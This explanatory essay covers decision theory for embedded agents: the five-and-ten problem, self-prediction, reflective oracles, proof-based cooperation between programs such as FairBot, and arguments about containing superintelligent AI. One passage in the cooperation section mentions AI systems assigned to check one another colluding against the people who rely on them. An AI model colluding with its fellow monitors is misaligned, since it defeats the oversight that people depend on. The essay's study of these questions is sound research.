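An agent that uses probabilities typically rates an act by the payoff it expects given that it takes the act. To calculate this, it divides by the probability of taking the act, so the result is undefined if that probability is zero. Real agents avoid this problem because their hardware might fail, so they can't be completely certain what they will do.

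A little doubt makes the result defined but not necessarily sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that will almost certainly choose a poor act and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent reasons that if it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and will pay a lot to be reset. If the best act is taking the $10 note and the reset costs $8, the agent values the $10 note at about $2 and still takes the $5 note.

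Agents that learn from experience can get stuck in the same way. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that relies on a logical inductor. A trader influences the agent's choice with bets that never lose money, so it can do the same in the next round. For example, a bet that taking the $10 note will turn out badly loses no money if it keeps the agent from taking the note.

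The usual remedy is exploration: the agent occasionally takes each action at random and sees what happens. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent must be unable to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its normal choices.

An agent that explores would probably learn to take the $10, but exploration can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is very good at judging character. The agent might profit from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but it wouldn't get the job if it had a habit of stealing. Random thefts therefore don't show the agent what would happen if it became a thief.

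Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Demski reports, without giving the full proof, that a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem. But a simple learning program that never reasons about its own proofs will cross, get its 10 points and keep crossing if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough.

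### What would happen if the agent chose otherwise

The agent that takes the $5 relies on a logical conditional, "if I take $10, I get $0", when it needs to know what would happen if it took the $10. In causal decision theory, the agent works this out by supposing a different act, keeping the act's causes as they were, and working out the effects. This gives the right result for the two notes. Soares and Fallenstein object that someone first has to specify which part of the world is the agent's act, which is hard if the agent runs on several machines. The method also leaves out the logical connection between an agent and its exact copies, which matters when they try to cooperate.

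*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent reason about copies of itself, each forced to take a different action. A commenter replies that this brings back the barrier between agent and world that theories of embedded agents were supposed to remove. This is a fair objection to the suggestion as a general theory, but the barrier is harmless when the agent only has to decide which of two notes is worth more.

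Determinism raises a similar problem in philosophy. If the past and the laws of nature fix what you do, then you could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) points out that, on the standard account of "what would happen if", causal decision theory then recommends denying Newtonian physics, however confident you are that it is true. One of the paper's two repairs adds impossible worlds, in which the laws hold and you still act differently.

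An agent that knows its own program would need a similar way to reason about mathematical impossibilities, because a fixed program mathematically cannot give a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory, which asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure had a different output. The paper acknowledges that a full version of functional decision theory requires a theory of such impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal theory of them suitable for making decisions, and they doubted whether a satisfactory general method exists.

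Recent research concentrates on agents that choose their actions even though they also predict them. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to simpler ones, but it doesn't treat itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant that predicts its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions would prevent this agent from learning even a world that always gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. No program can generate this sequence, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce it. With a standard correction to its probabilities, the agent learns every deterministic world, whatever sequence of actions it takes.

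*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a self-predicting agent's hypotheses include the true one, its predictions converge on the truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable world. This shows that self-prediction and choice are compatible, at least for agents with unlimited computing power. But the predictions converge only for the events that actually happen, so the agent could still be wrong about the result of taking a note it never takes.

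### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

The chicken rule keeps an agent from knowing which act it will reject. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi claim that every rational agent is similarly limited while deciding what to do, because it can't assign probabilities to its own options. Rabinowicz (2002) examines two of their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*

One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own choices assumes that a person's probability for an event shows in the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and is offered an even-odds bet that she will take the $5. If the stake is $1, she should decline, because winning would leave her with $6 when she could have had $10. If the stake is $10, she should accept and take the $5, which leaves her with $15. The odds are the same in both cases, so her willingness to bet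 doesn't reveal a probability. The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless, since she chooses by comparing what the options are worth, not how likely she is to take them.

James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that the betting argument depends on a flawed way of measuring belief. This seems right. The larger bet gives her a new reason to take the $5, so it changes the probability it was meant to measure. She could still have had a probability before the bet was offered, just as a drop of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it.

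Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* answers the objection that these probabilities are useless by proposing many roles for them. They can be useful for other decisions. For example, someone who is still considering a job in another city, but thinks she will probably accept it, has a reason to start looking at flats there.

Levi also argues that if she is certain that she will take the $10, then taking the $5 is no longer a possibility for her, and the rule "choose the best option" has nothing left to exclude. But an option can remain in her power even though she is sure she won't use it, because she would get the $5 if she reached for it. Joyce adds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so she can be certain that she will take the $10 because she has decided to.

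Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the thesis against Rabinowicz. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), also criticizes some of the arguments for it, but thinks Hájek overlooks its most plausible version. A smoker who is deciding whether to quit may know that most attempts fail, and this is a good reason to buy nicotine patches. But if she treats the failure rate as settling what she will do, she has stopped deciding. This supports limiting how she uses a prediction while she deliberates, but it doesn't show that she can't have one.

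### People who know what they will choose

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can fail if it can prove facts about its own choice, compares acts by logical conditionals and has no protection against misleading proofs. Some agents with such protection still fail on Troll Bridge. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, includes misleading proofs in a survey of weaknesses that even a superintelligent system might have. None of this rules out a goal or an action. In the five-and-ten problem, the goal is to get more money, and a one-line program that always takes the larger note achieves it.

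People often know what they will choose and still choose it for a reason. If somebody offers you the two notes, you know you will take the $10, and you know it because $10 is more. A vegetarian can be sure she will order the lentils and still tell you correctly what the steak would cost. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if you try to imagine taking the $5, you may come to an absurd conclusion, for example that you must have gone blind. The absurdity does no harm, because you still see that you would end up with less money. In the first version of the troll's bridge, a person who is confident that arithmetic is consistent would walk across.

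These people show that an agent can foresee its choice and still make it for a reason. But they don't deduce their choices from a complete description of their own brains, so they aren't examples of how an agent with that much self-knowledge should reason. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands well enough to write down as a formal procedure.

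## Predicting an agent that reacts to the prediction

The chicken rule makes an agent do whatever it has proved it will not do. An agent can treat other people's predictions the same way. Suppose a psychologist announces whether a man will turn his head left or right, and he always turns it the other way. No announcement can be correct, however much she knows about him. She may still know what he will do. If she writes "right" on a piece of paper and says "left" aloud, her written prediction will be correct.

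A contrarian program can compute the prediction itself, even if nobody announces it. Let P be a program that reads the code of any other program and always answers "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, we can write a program C that obtains its own code, runs P on it and outputs the opposite of P's answer, so P is wrong about C. This is the same argument as the proof of Turing's theorem, with left and right in place of halting and looping.

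### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) used this idea to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even by a predictor who keeps quiet. His argument has three conditions:

1. The chooser is rational and can take any of several options.
2. She would rather prove the predictor wrong than get any particular option.
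3. She knows all the information the predictor will use, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose the information implies that she will choose option A. She works this out and chooses something else, so some of the information must have been false. If all of it is true, then it can't imply which option she will choose. Scriven contrasts this with the ordinary case in which a forecaster must keep a forecast secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

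The predictor can still guess, but has no grounds for confidence in the guess. A third person who knows what the predictor will say may be able to predict the chooser, if the chooser isn't trying to prove that person wrong too. With ten options, the chooser can prove at most nine different predictions wrong at once.

Scriven thinks the argument shows that determinism doesn't imply predictability, since somebody could still explain the choice exactly afterwards. Program C supports his view, because it is deterministic and P still predicts it incorrectly. Takács goes further and concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. The argument counts against scientific determinism in Karl Popper's sense, that a predictor inside the world could foresee every event, but not against the view that the past and the laws of nature fix the future.

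### How much calculation each side needs

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time and memory at once. The predictor's failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if he had enough of both to finish his calculation, and the chooser needs enough to repeat that calculation.

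To see why this is doubtful, suppose the predictor and the chooser each try to simulate the other, and a simulation takes longer than the calculation it copies. If the predictor has an hour and the chooser has ten minutes, she runs out of time and falls back on some other way of choosing, which he has time to work out. If the times are swapped, she can defeat any prediction he makes, but a predictor with more time might have succeeded. They can't both finish, because each calculation would have to take longer than the other.

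For every predictor there may be a chooser who can defeat him, but Scriven needs a single chooser who can defeat every predictor. Program C defeats P, but a different predictor can run C, wait for it to stop and report the result correctly. As Lewis and Richardson point out, reversing the prediction wouldn't help P, because C responds to P's final answer.

Scriven could reply that the chooser may take as long as she likes. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then do the same, and each might wait forever for the other to finish. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. This seems to me a good reply to Scriven's general claim, but it leaves a real problem for predictors. A chooser who can afford to repeat the predictor's calculation, or who finds his notes, can prove him wrong. (A program can defeat its examiner in the same way.)

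### Learning to predict a sequence

Even a predictor that learns from its mistakes can't do well on everything, as Hilary Putnam proved in 1963. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for the next digit. No predictor can both be a program and learn every sequence that a program can print. If the predictor is a program, another program can run it and, at each step, print a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence.

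A sequence on which a predictor is always wrong can be very simple. Suppose a predictor starts by predicting 0 and after that always predicts that the last digit will repeat. It is wrong at every step on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that every computable predictor that outputs a definite next digit has a computable sequence like this, and that the program that prints the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Predicting at random doesn't help much, because the sequence can then use whichever digit the predictor is less likely to output.

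To learn every sequence that some program of at most n bits can print, a predictor must therefore be about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequences it was supposed to learn would include its own contrarian sequence.

Legg also proves that predictors of about this length exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing digits forever. The predictor runs all the programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed one digit more than it has seen. It then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the digits it has seen. After enough digits, only the programs that print forever are left, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. But someone has to write h into the predictor. No single program can compute h for every n, since a short predictor could then learn to predict sequences far more complex than its length allows.

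Narrower classes can be much easier to predict. A short program can eventually predict any sequence that repeats a block forever, however long and complicated the block, by looking for the shortest repeating block consistent with the digits so far. The program's contrarian sequence doesn't repeat a block forever, so it lies outside the class.

A program can also combine other predictors by averaging their probabilities, giving more weight to those that have done well. Suppose a predictor's loss on each digit is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the digit that came next, so a 50% forecast has a loss of one bit. If one of the predictors starts with a weight of 1/1000, the combination's total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than 10 bits, on any sequence of any length.

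The guarantee holds even for the sequence designed to defeat the combination. Over 10,000 digits of that sequence, the combination's loss is at least 10,000 bits, so the loss of the predictor that started at 1/1000 is at least 9,990 bits. Predicting each digit with 50/50 odds would give a loss of 10,000 bits. So the combination does badly here only because the predictor it draws on also does badly.

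No program can list all computable predictors and nothing else, by the argument about total computable procedures, so we can't combine them by working through such a list. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a universal method that avoids this problem by including programs that may never answer. The resulting predictor is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach the right value, but there is no way to tell how close the latest guess is. Sterkenburg explains that this is little use in practice because a forecaster must stop at some guess. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

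### Agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other's choice. If the first is going to show heads, the second will show tails. The first can predict that, so it will show tails instead. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever stops.

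*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to restore a consistent answer. A reflective oracle, the device from the procrastination example, takes a program and a number p. It outputs yes if the program returns 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A contrarian program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 50%. It returns 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no.

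| How often the oracle says yes | Probability that the program returns 1 | What the oracle should have said |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | Always no |
| 80% of the time | 20% | Always no |
| 50% of the time | 50% | Either answer is allowed |
| Never | 100% | Always yes |

Only the third row is consistent. In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which side of the coin has the higher expected payoff. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would certainly show tails, and then the first would certainly show tails too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with heads and tails swapped, so each player must show heads exactly half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and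 that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle makes them play it.

The oracle gives the correct odds but doesn't say which side the coin will show. Scriven had argued that a contrarian could also falsify predictions of odds. If the predictor says he will choose one of the first half of his options r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But if r is 50, this makes the prediction true. He can falsify every possible figure only if his behaviour jumps at some point, for example if he always chooses from the first half when the forecast is 50% or lower, and never when it is higher. A reflective oracle can predict even contrarians whose behaviour jumps, because it doesn't let them find out the exact probability. When the true probability is 50%, it answers at random.

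### Why there is still no practical predictor

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that a limit-computable one exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies such oracles to players who must learn each other's strategies. Standard theorems show that a player will learn to predict an opponent if its initial beliefs give the opponent's real strategy some positive probability. This condition is hard to meet for both players at once, because each one's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. For decades, researchers could meet it only for small classes of strategies.

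When players share a reflective oracle, one class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to uncertainty about which strategy in the class the opponent is using. If two players who use these best responses play matching pennies repeatedly and care mainly about the current round, they end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues can use what they learn about themselves to learn about others. For instance, if two AI systems come from the same base model, one can treat its own likely choice as evidence about the other's.

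These results show that mutual prediction is consistent, but they don't provide a runnable predictor. A program that approximates the oracle gives no sign when it has reached the right answer. If someone stops it after a fixed time, it becomes an ordinary program, and a contrarian with enough time can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

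A limited version is computable. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They reduce finding consistent answers to finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game, which a program can do. In a small enough world, a program can therefore calculate the odds for agents that react to those odds.

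### Public forecasts that come true

Pollsters face the same difficulty, because voters read the polls. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper, showed that a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Suppose some voters prefer to help the underdog, so that if a pollster forecasts a vote share of p for a candidate, her actual share is 0.7 − 0.4p:

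| Published forecast | Actual vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |

To find the correct forecast, the pollster solves p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5.

A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. The vote can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises between those limits, the vote must equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%.

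The pollster needs to know how voters will react to her forecast, or find out by trial. If she starts at 70% and always publishes the latest result as her next forecast, she gets 42%, then 53.2%, 48.7% and 50.5%. These results approach the correct forecast because each extra point in the forecast changes the vote by only 0.4 points. If it changed the vote by more than a point, the forecasts would swing further and further from the correct one, even though a correct one existed.

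Scriven objects that real voters may not react continuously. Some may switch sides as soon as a forecast shows their candidate winning. Suppose a candidate gets 55% if the forecast is 50% or lower, and 45% if it is higher. Then every forecast is wrong. This objection is serious in close races, since 50% is where a forecast changes from defeat to victory. It matters less when the lead is large. If 60% of voters support a candidate and 5% of all voters will desert her once she seems to be winning, the pollster can correctly forecast 55%.

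Scriven adds that the pollster succeeds only because she knows two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how they react to one. A rich contrarian who learned both could spoil the forecast. But if he can change only his own vote in an electorate of a million, he shifts the result by about 0.0001 percentage points, which matters only if the forecast has to be exact.

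People often predict someone's behavior correctly even when they tell that person the prediction. If you tell a kind friend that she will stop to help an injured stranger, she won't walk past just to prove you wrong. People can even predict a contrarian, as long as they don't reveal their real prediction. For example, a parent who says "I bet you can't finish those carrots" expects the child to finish them.

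## Cooperating with an agent whose choice depends on one's own

A contrarian reacts to a prediction by making it false. Other agents do something only if they can predict that somebody else will do it too. Suppose two agents will each cooperate only once they know that the other will. Each has to wait for the other's decision, so neither seems able to start. If this reasoning were correct, two such agents could never cooperate, no matter how intelligent they were or how much they both wanted to.

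The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch's 2016 paper uses these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

You get one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating.

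The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. J. V. Howard, Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 points each. Neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect against it, leaving it with at most 1 point. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But adding even a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

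### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if and only if there is a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose that two programmers have each written a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that both cooperate:

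1. If PA proves B, the first FairBot cooperates. So □B → A, and likewise □A → B. PA can establish both facts from the two programs.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A and it proves B, so by line 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each agent needs only a proof about the other's program, and that proof exists whether or not anyone has run the programs yet. So the argument that neither can start is wrong to assume that each must wait for the other's decision.

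Löb's theorem, a result about self-reference, stops a parent from approving an equally strong successor, but it lets the two FairBots cooperate where that seemed impossible. They are built so that □φ → φ is provable when φ is "we both cooperate", and φ then follows by the theorem.

Critch argues that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. This is a reply to the objection that a FairBot should still defect at the last moment, since printing "defect" can't affect what the other program prints if the two run in separate rooms and answer simultaneously. A program that printed "defect" against FairBot would have different code, and if PA is sound, it contains no proof that such a program cooperates. FairBot would therefore defect too.

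When FairBot meets a program that cooperates with everyone, it cooperates and gets 2 points, although it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, as FairBot requires, and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

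| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot must use PA+1, the stronger system, to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists because it assumes PA is consistent, but PA can't, since it would then prove its own consistency.

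Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of an unconditional cooperator, which may seem unkind, by pointing out that many things in the world behave like one without deserving anything in return. A cold virus, for example, "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. They don't regard PrudentBot as the best possible program, because no program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

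### Proofs short enough to find

A real program can't search forever, so let FairBot(k) be a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do against each other. None of them gave the right answer for a valid reason, and most expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

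Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate. From the program's code, T proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and that T proves this. The proof fits within the limit because one general argument of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular value adds little more than the digits of that number, such as the ten digits of a billion.

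The theorem requires a proof system that can represent every computable function. The system must also write numbers compactly, because PA's usual notation for five is SSSSS0, and writing k this way would already exceed a limit of k characters. Critch also lets proofs define abbreviations. When a short proof exists, the system must be able to prove that such a proof exists without using too many more characters. Under these conditions, any two programs will cooperate with each other, even if they aren't copies of FairBot, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

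Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ may have to be than the proof of □φ → φ. Searching all texts in alphabetical order for a proof would take far too long, but a program can try promising proofs first, as Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. If both programs start with the proof of their own cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second.

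### Similar rules, opposite results

The 2022 paper also examines FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough limit both defect, even though each cooperates by default. T can prove that if it proves they both defect, each will find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, T therefore does prove that they defect, so they do. With both FairBot and CupodBot, two copies end up taking whichever action the program takes when it finds a proof.

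Another of their programs cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Such a conditional could be true merely because the program defects, as with the misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem. This is harmless here because the program cooperates once it finds the proof. The "if" part is then true, so if T is sound, the opponent cooperates too. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other.

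The opposite rule is a disaster. Consider a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that with a large enough limit it defects against everyone:

1. Suppose T proves that the program will defect. T then also proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", because the "if" part is false.
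2. The program finds this proof and defects.
3. So if T proves that the program will defect, it will. By Löb's theorem, T proves it.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when FairBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), which the 2022 paper had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program, which suggests that the two act in opposite ways. Critch and colleagues had warned that this argument was incomplete, because the proof system might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by using PA with two extra symbols for the acts and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without stating which. Swapping the symbols turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the programs do act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

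They checked these results, and FairBot's cooperation with itself, in the proof-checking language Lean. PrudentBot's proof searches are harder to limit. In their version, both searches use the same proof system and the same length limit k. Two copies can cooperate only if the system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. It is an open question whether the system can do this.

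### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler way to prove cooperation, which *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies to groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that a proof that everyone will cooperate would be enough to make everyone cooperate. Suppose that the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Payor's lemma is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Each of these lines is a theorem of T:

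1. x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1, by carrying provability over.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because T has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is already the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so the lemma establishes cooperation only in cases where Löb's theorem would too. Its advantage is that the proof needs neither the diagonal lemma nor the principle □φ → □□φ. The post estimates that proving a group's cooperation this way takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen if one has to prove Löb's theorem first.

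One reader of the post pointed out that if a member could prove that there is no proof of x, then □x → x would hold trivially, and the member would cooperate for a bad reason. Payor replied that this never happens, because a proof that x is unprovable would also prove that the system is consistent, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The lemma may also help agents that rely on high probability instead of proof. Löb's theorem fails for these agents, and according to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, this seemed to rule out a probabilistic version of FairBot's reasoning. Payor's proof avoids the step that fails, □φ → □□φ. A conclusion can also be less probable than its premises. For example, two premises that are each 95% probable may support a conclusion that is only 90% probable. But line 2 only goes from x to a logical consequence of x, which is always at least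 as probable as x. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

### What the agents must know about each other

FairBots can cooperate without using the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues show that both systems only need to include a common system in which the argument from Löb's theorem works. For example, one FairBot could use PA+1 while the other used PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would cooperate, because PA alone contains the proof they need. But the FairBot with the false axiom would not be safe, because it would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. That opponent always defects, because PA is consistent.

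Simulation, like proof, can resolve this circularity. Levine describes programs that run their opponent's code and respond to the result, but sometimes act without running it. Suppose each program cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. This takes about twenty levels on average. Each program earlier in the chain then copies that move, so both original programs cooperate.

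Both methods depend on accurate information about the opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setting. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only a signal about which opponent they face. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the original game, so both players defect.

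They also ran simulations with eight simple programs, in which programs that scored well became more common. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every simulated population ended in full cooperation if one kind of signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every equilibrium was mutual defection if it removed only 47%. When the required probability was 50%, a signal that removed 14% was enough.

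These figures depend on the choice of programs, so we can't use them to estimate how much real agents need to know about each other. But they do show that this kind of cooperation is possible without complete transparency. Such cooperation isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that people assign to check one another. If those systems cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

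### Treaties that wait for every signature

People often make commitments that depend on each other. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it took effect in 1961, once all twelve had ratified it. A government could ratify without knowing whether the others would, because the treaty would not bind it until they all had. Business partners do the same when they sign a contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

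These agreements show that agents can cooperate even if each insists on the other's cooperation. They do so more simply than FairBot does, because the condition is part of what each party signs, so a party can sign first without risk. Many contracts also change the payoffs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists outside incentives and binding conditional commitments among the ways institutions make cooperation possible. A court that fined defectors 2 points in the game above would remove the dilemma by making defecting always worse than cooperating, whereas FairBots cooperate without a court.

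Critch and colleagues imagine a closer human parallel. Two institutions inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and each finds that the other will cooperate once it is confident of getting cooperation in return. They then sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement comes true if both institutions believe it, even though it isn't a contract and nobody enforces it. This is only a proposal, and Barasz and colleagues doubt that their theorems apply straightforwardly to governments or companies.

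Waiting for everyone also lets a single party block an agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and more than 25 years later several of them still had not.

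## Certifying that a program is safe or improved

Like FairBot, anyone deciding whether an AI system is safe to run must establish a fact about a program. Several papers argue from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that nobody can do this. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* announced one such result in its title. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* described another as "making perfect guaranteed alignment impossible".

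### A harm checker would solve the halting problem

The result that the Max Planck Society announced comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). Suppose there were a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and input and always reports correctly whether running the program on that input would harm people. The argument against it goes as follows:

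1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something that is known to harm people.
2. T harms nobody while it runs in isolation. So the new program harms people exactly if T halts on I.
3. Apply Harm to the new program. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
4. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Therefore Harm does not exist.

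Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. Their definition of containment requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so leaving the machine switched off wouldn't count as containment, even though it would prevent all the harm.

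Some questions about a machine are decidable even if it can run any program. An interpreter can run any script in its language, and no procedure can tell for every script whether the interpreter will finish. But if the interpreter has no way to open a network connection, it will never open one, whatever script it runs. The derivation depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption that a harmful operation is available after T halts. A real AI might have no separate harmful operation to remove, because it could do harm by ordinary means such as giving bad advice. That difficulty is serious, but it doesn't come from the halting problem.

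*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, the paper behind the King's College announcement, similarly infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But the interpreter is as expressive as a program can be, and one can still predict that it will stay off the network.

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that some programs are predictable despite Turing's theorem. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that their proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

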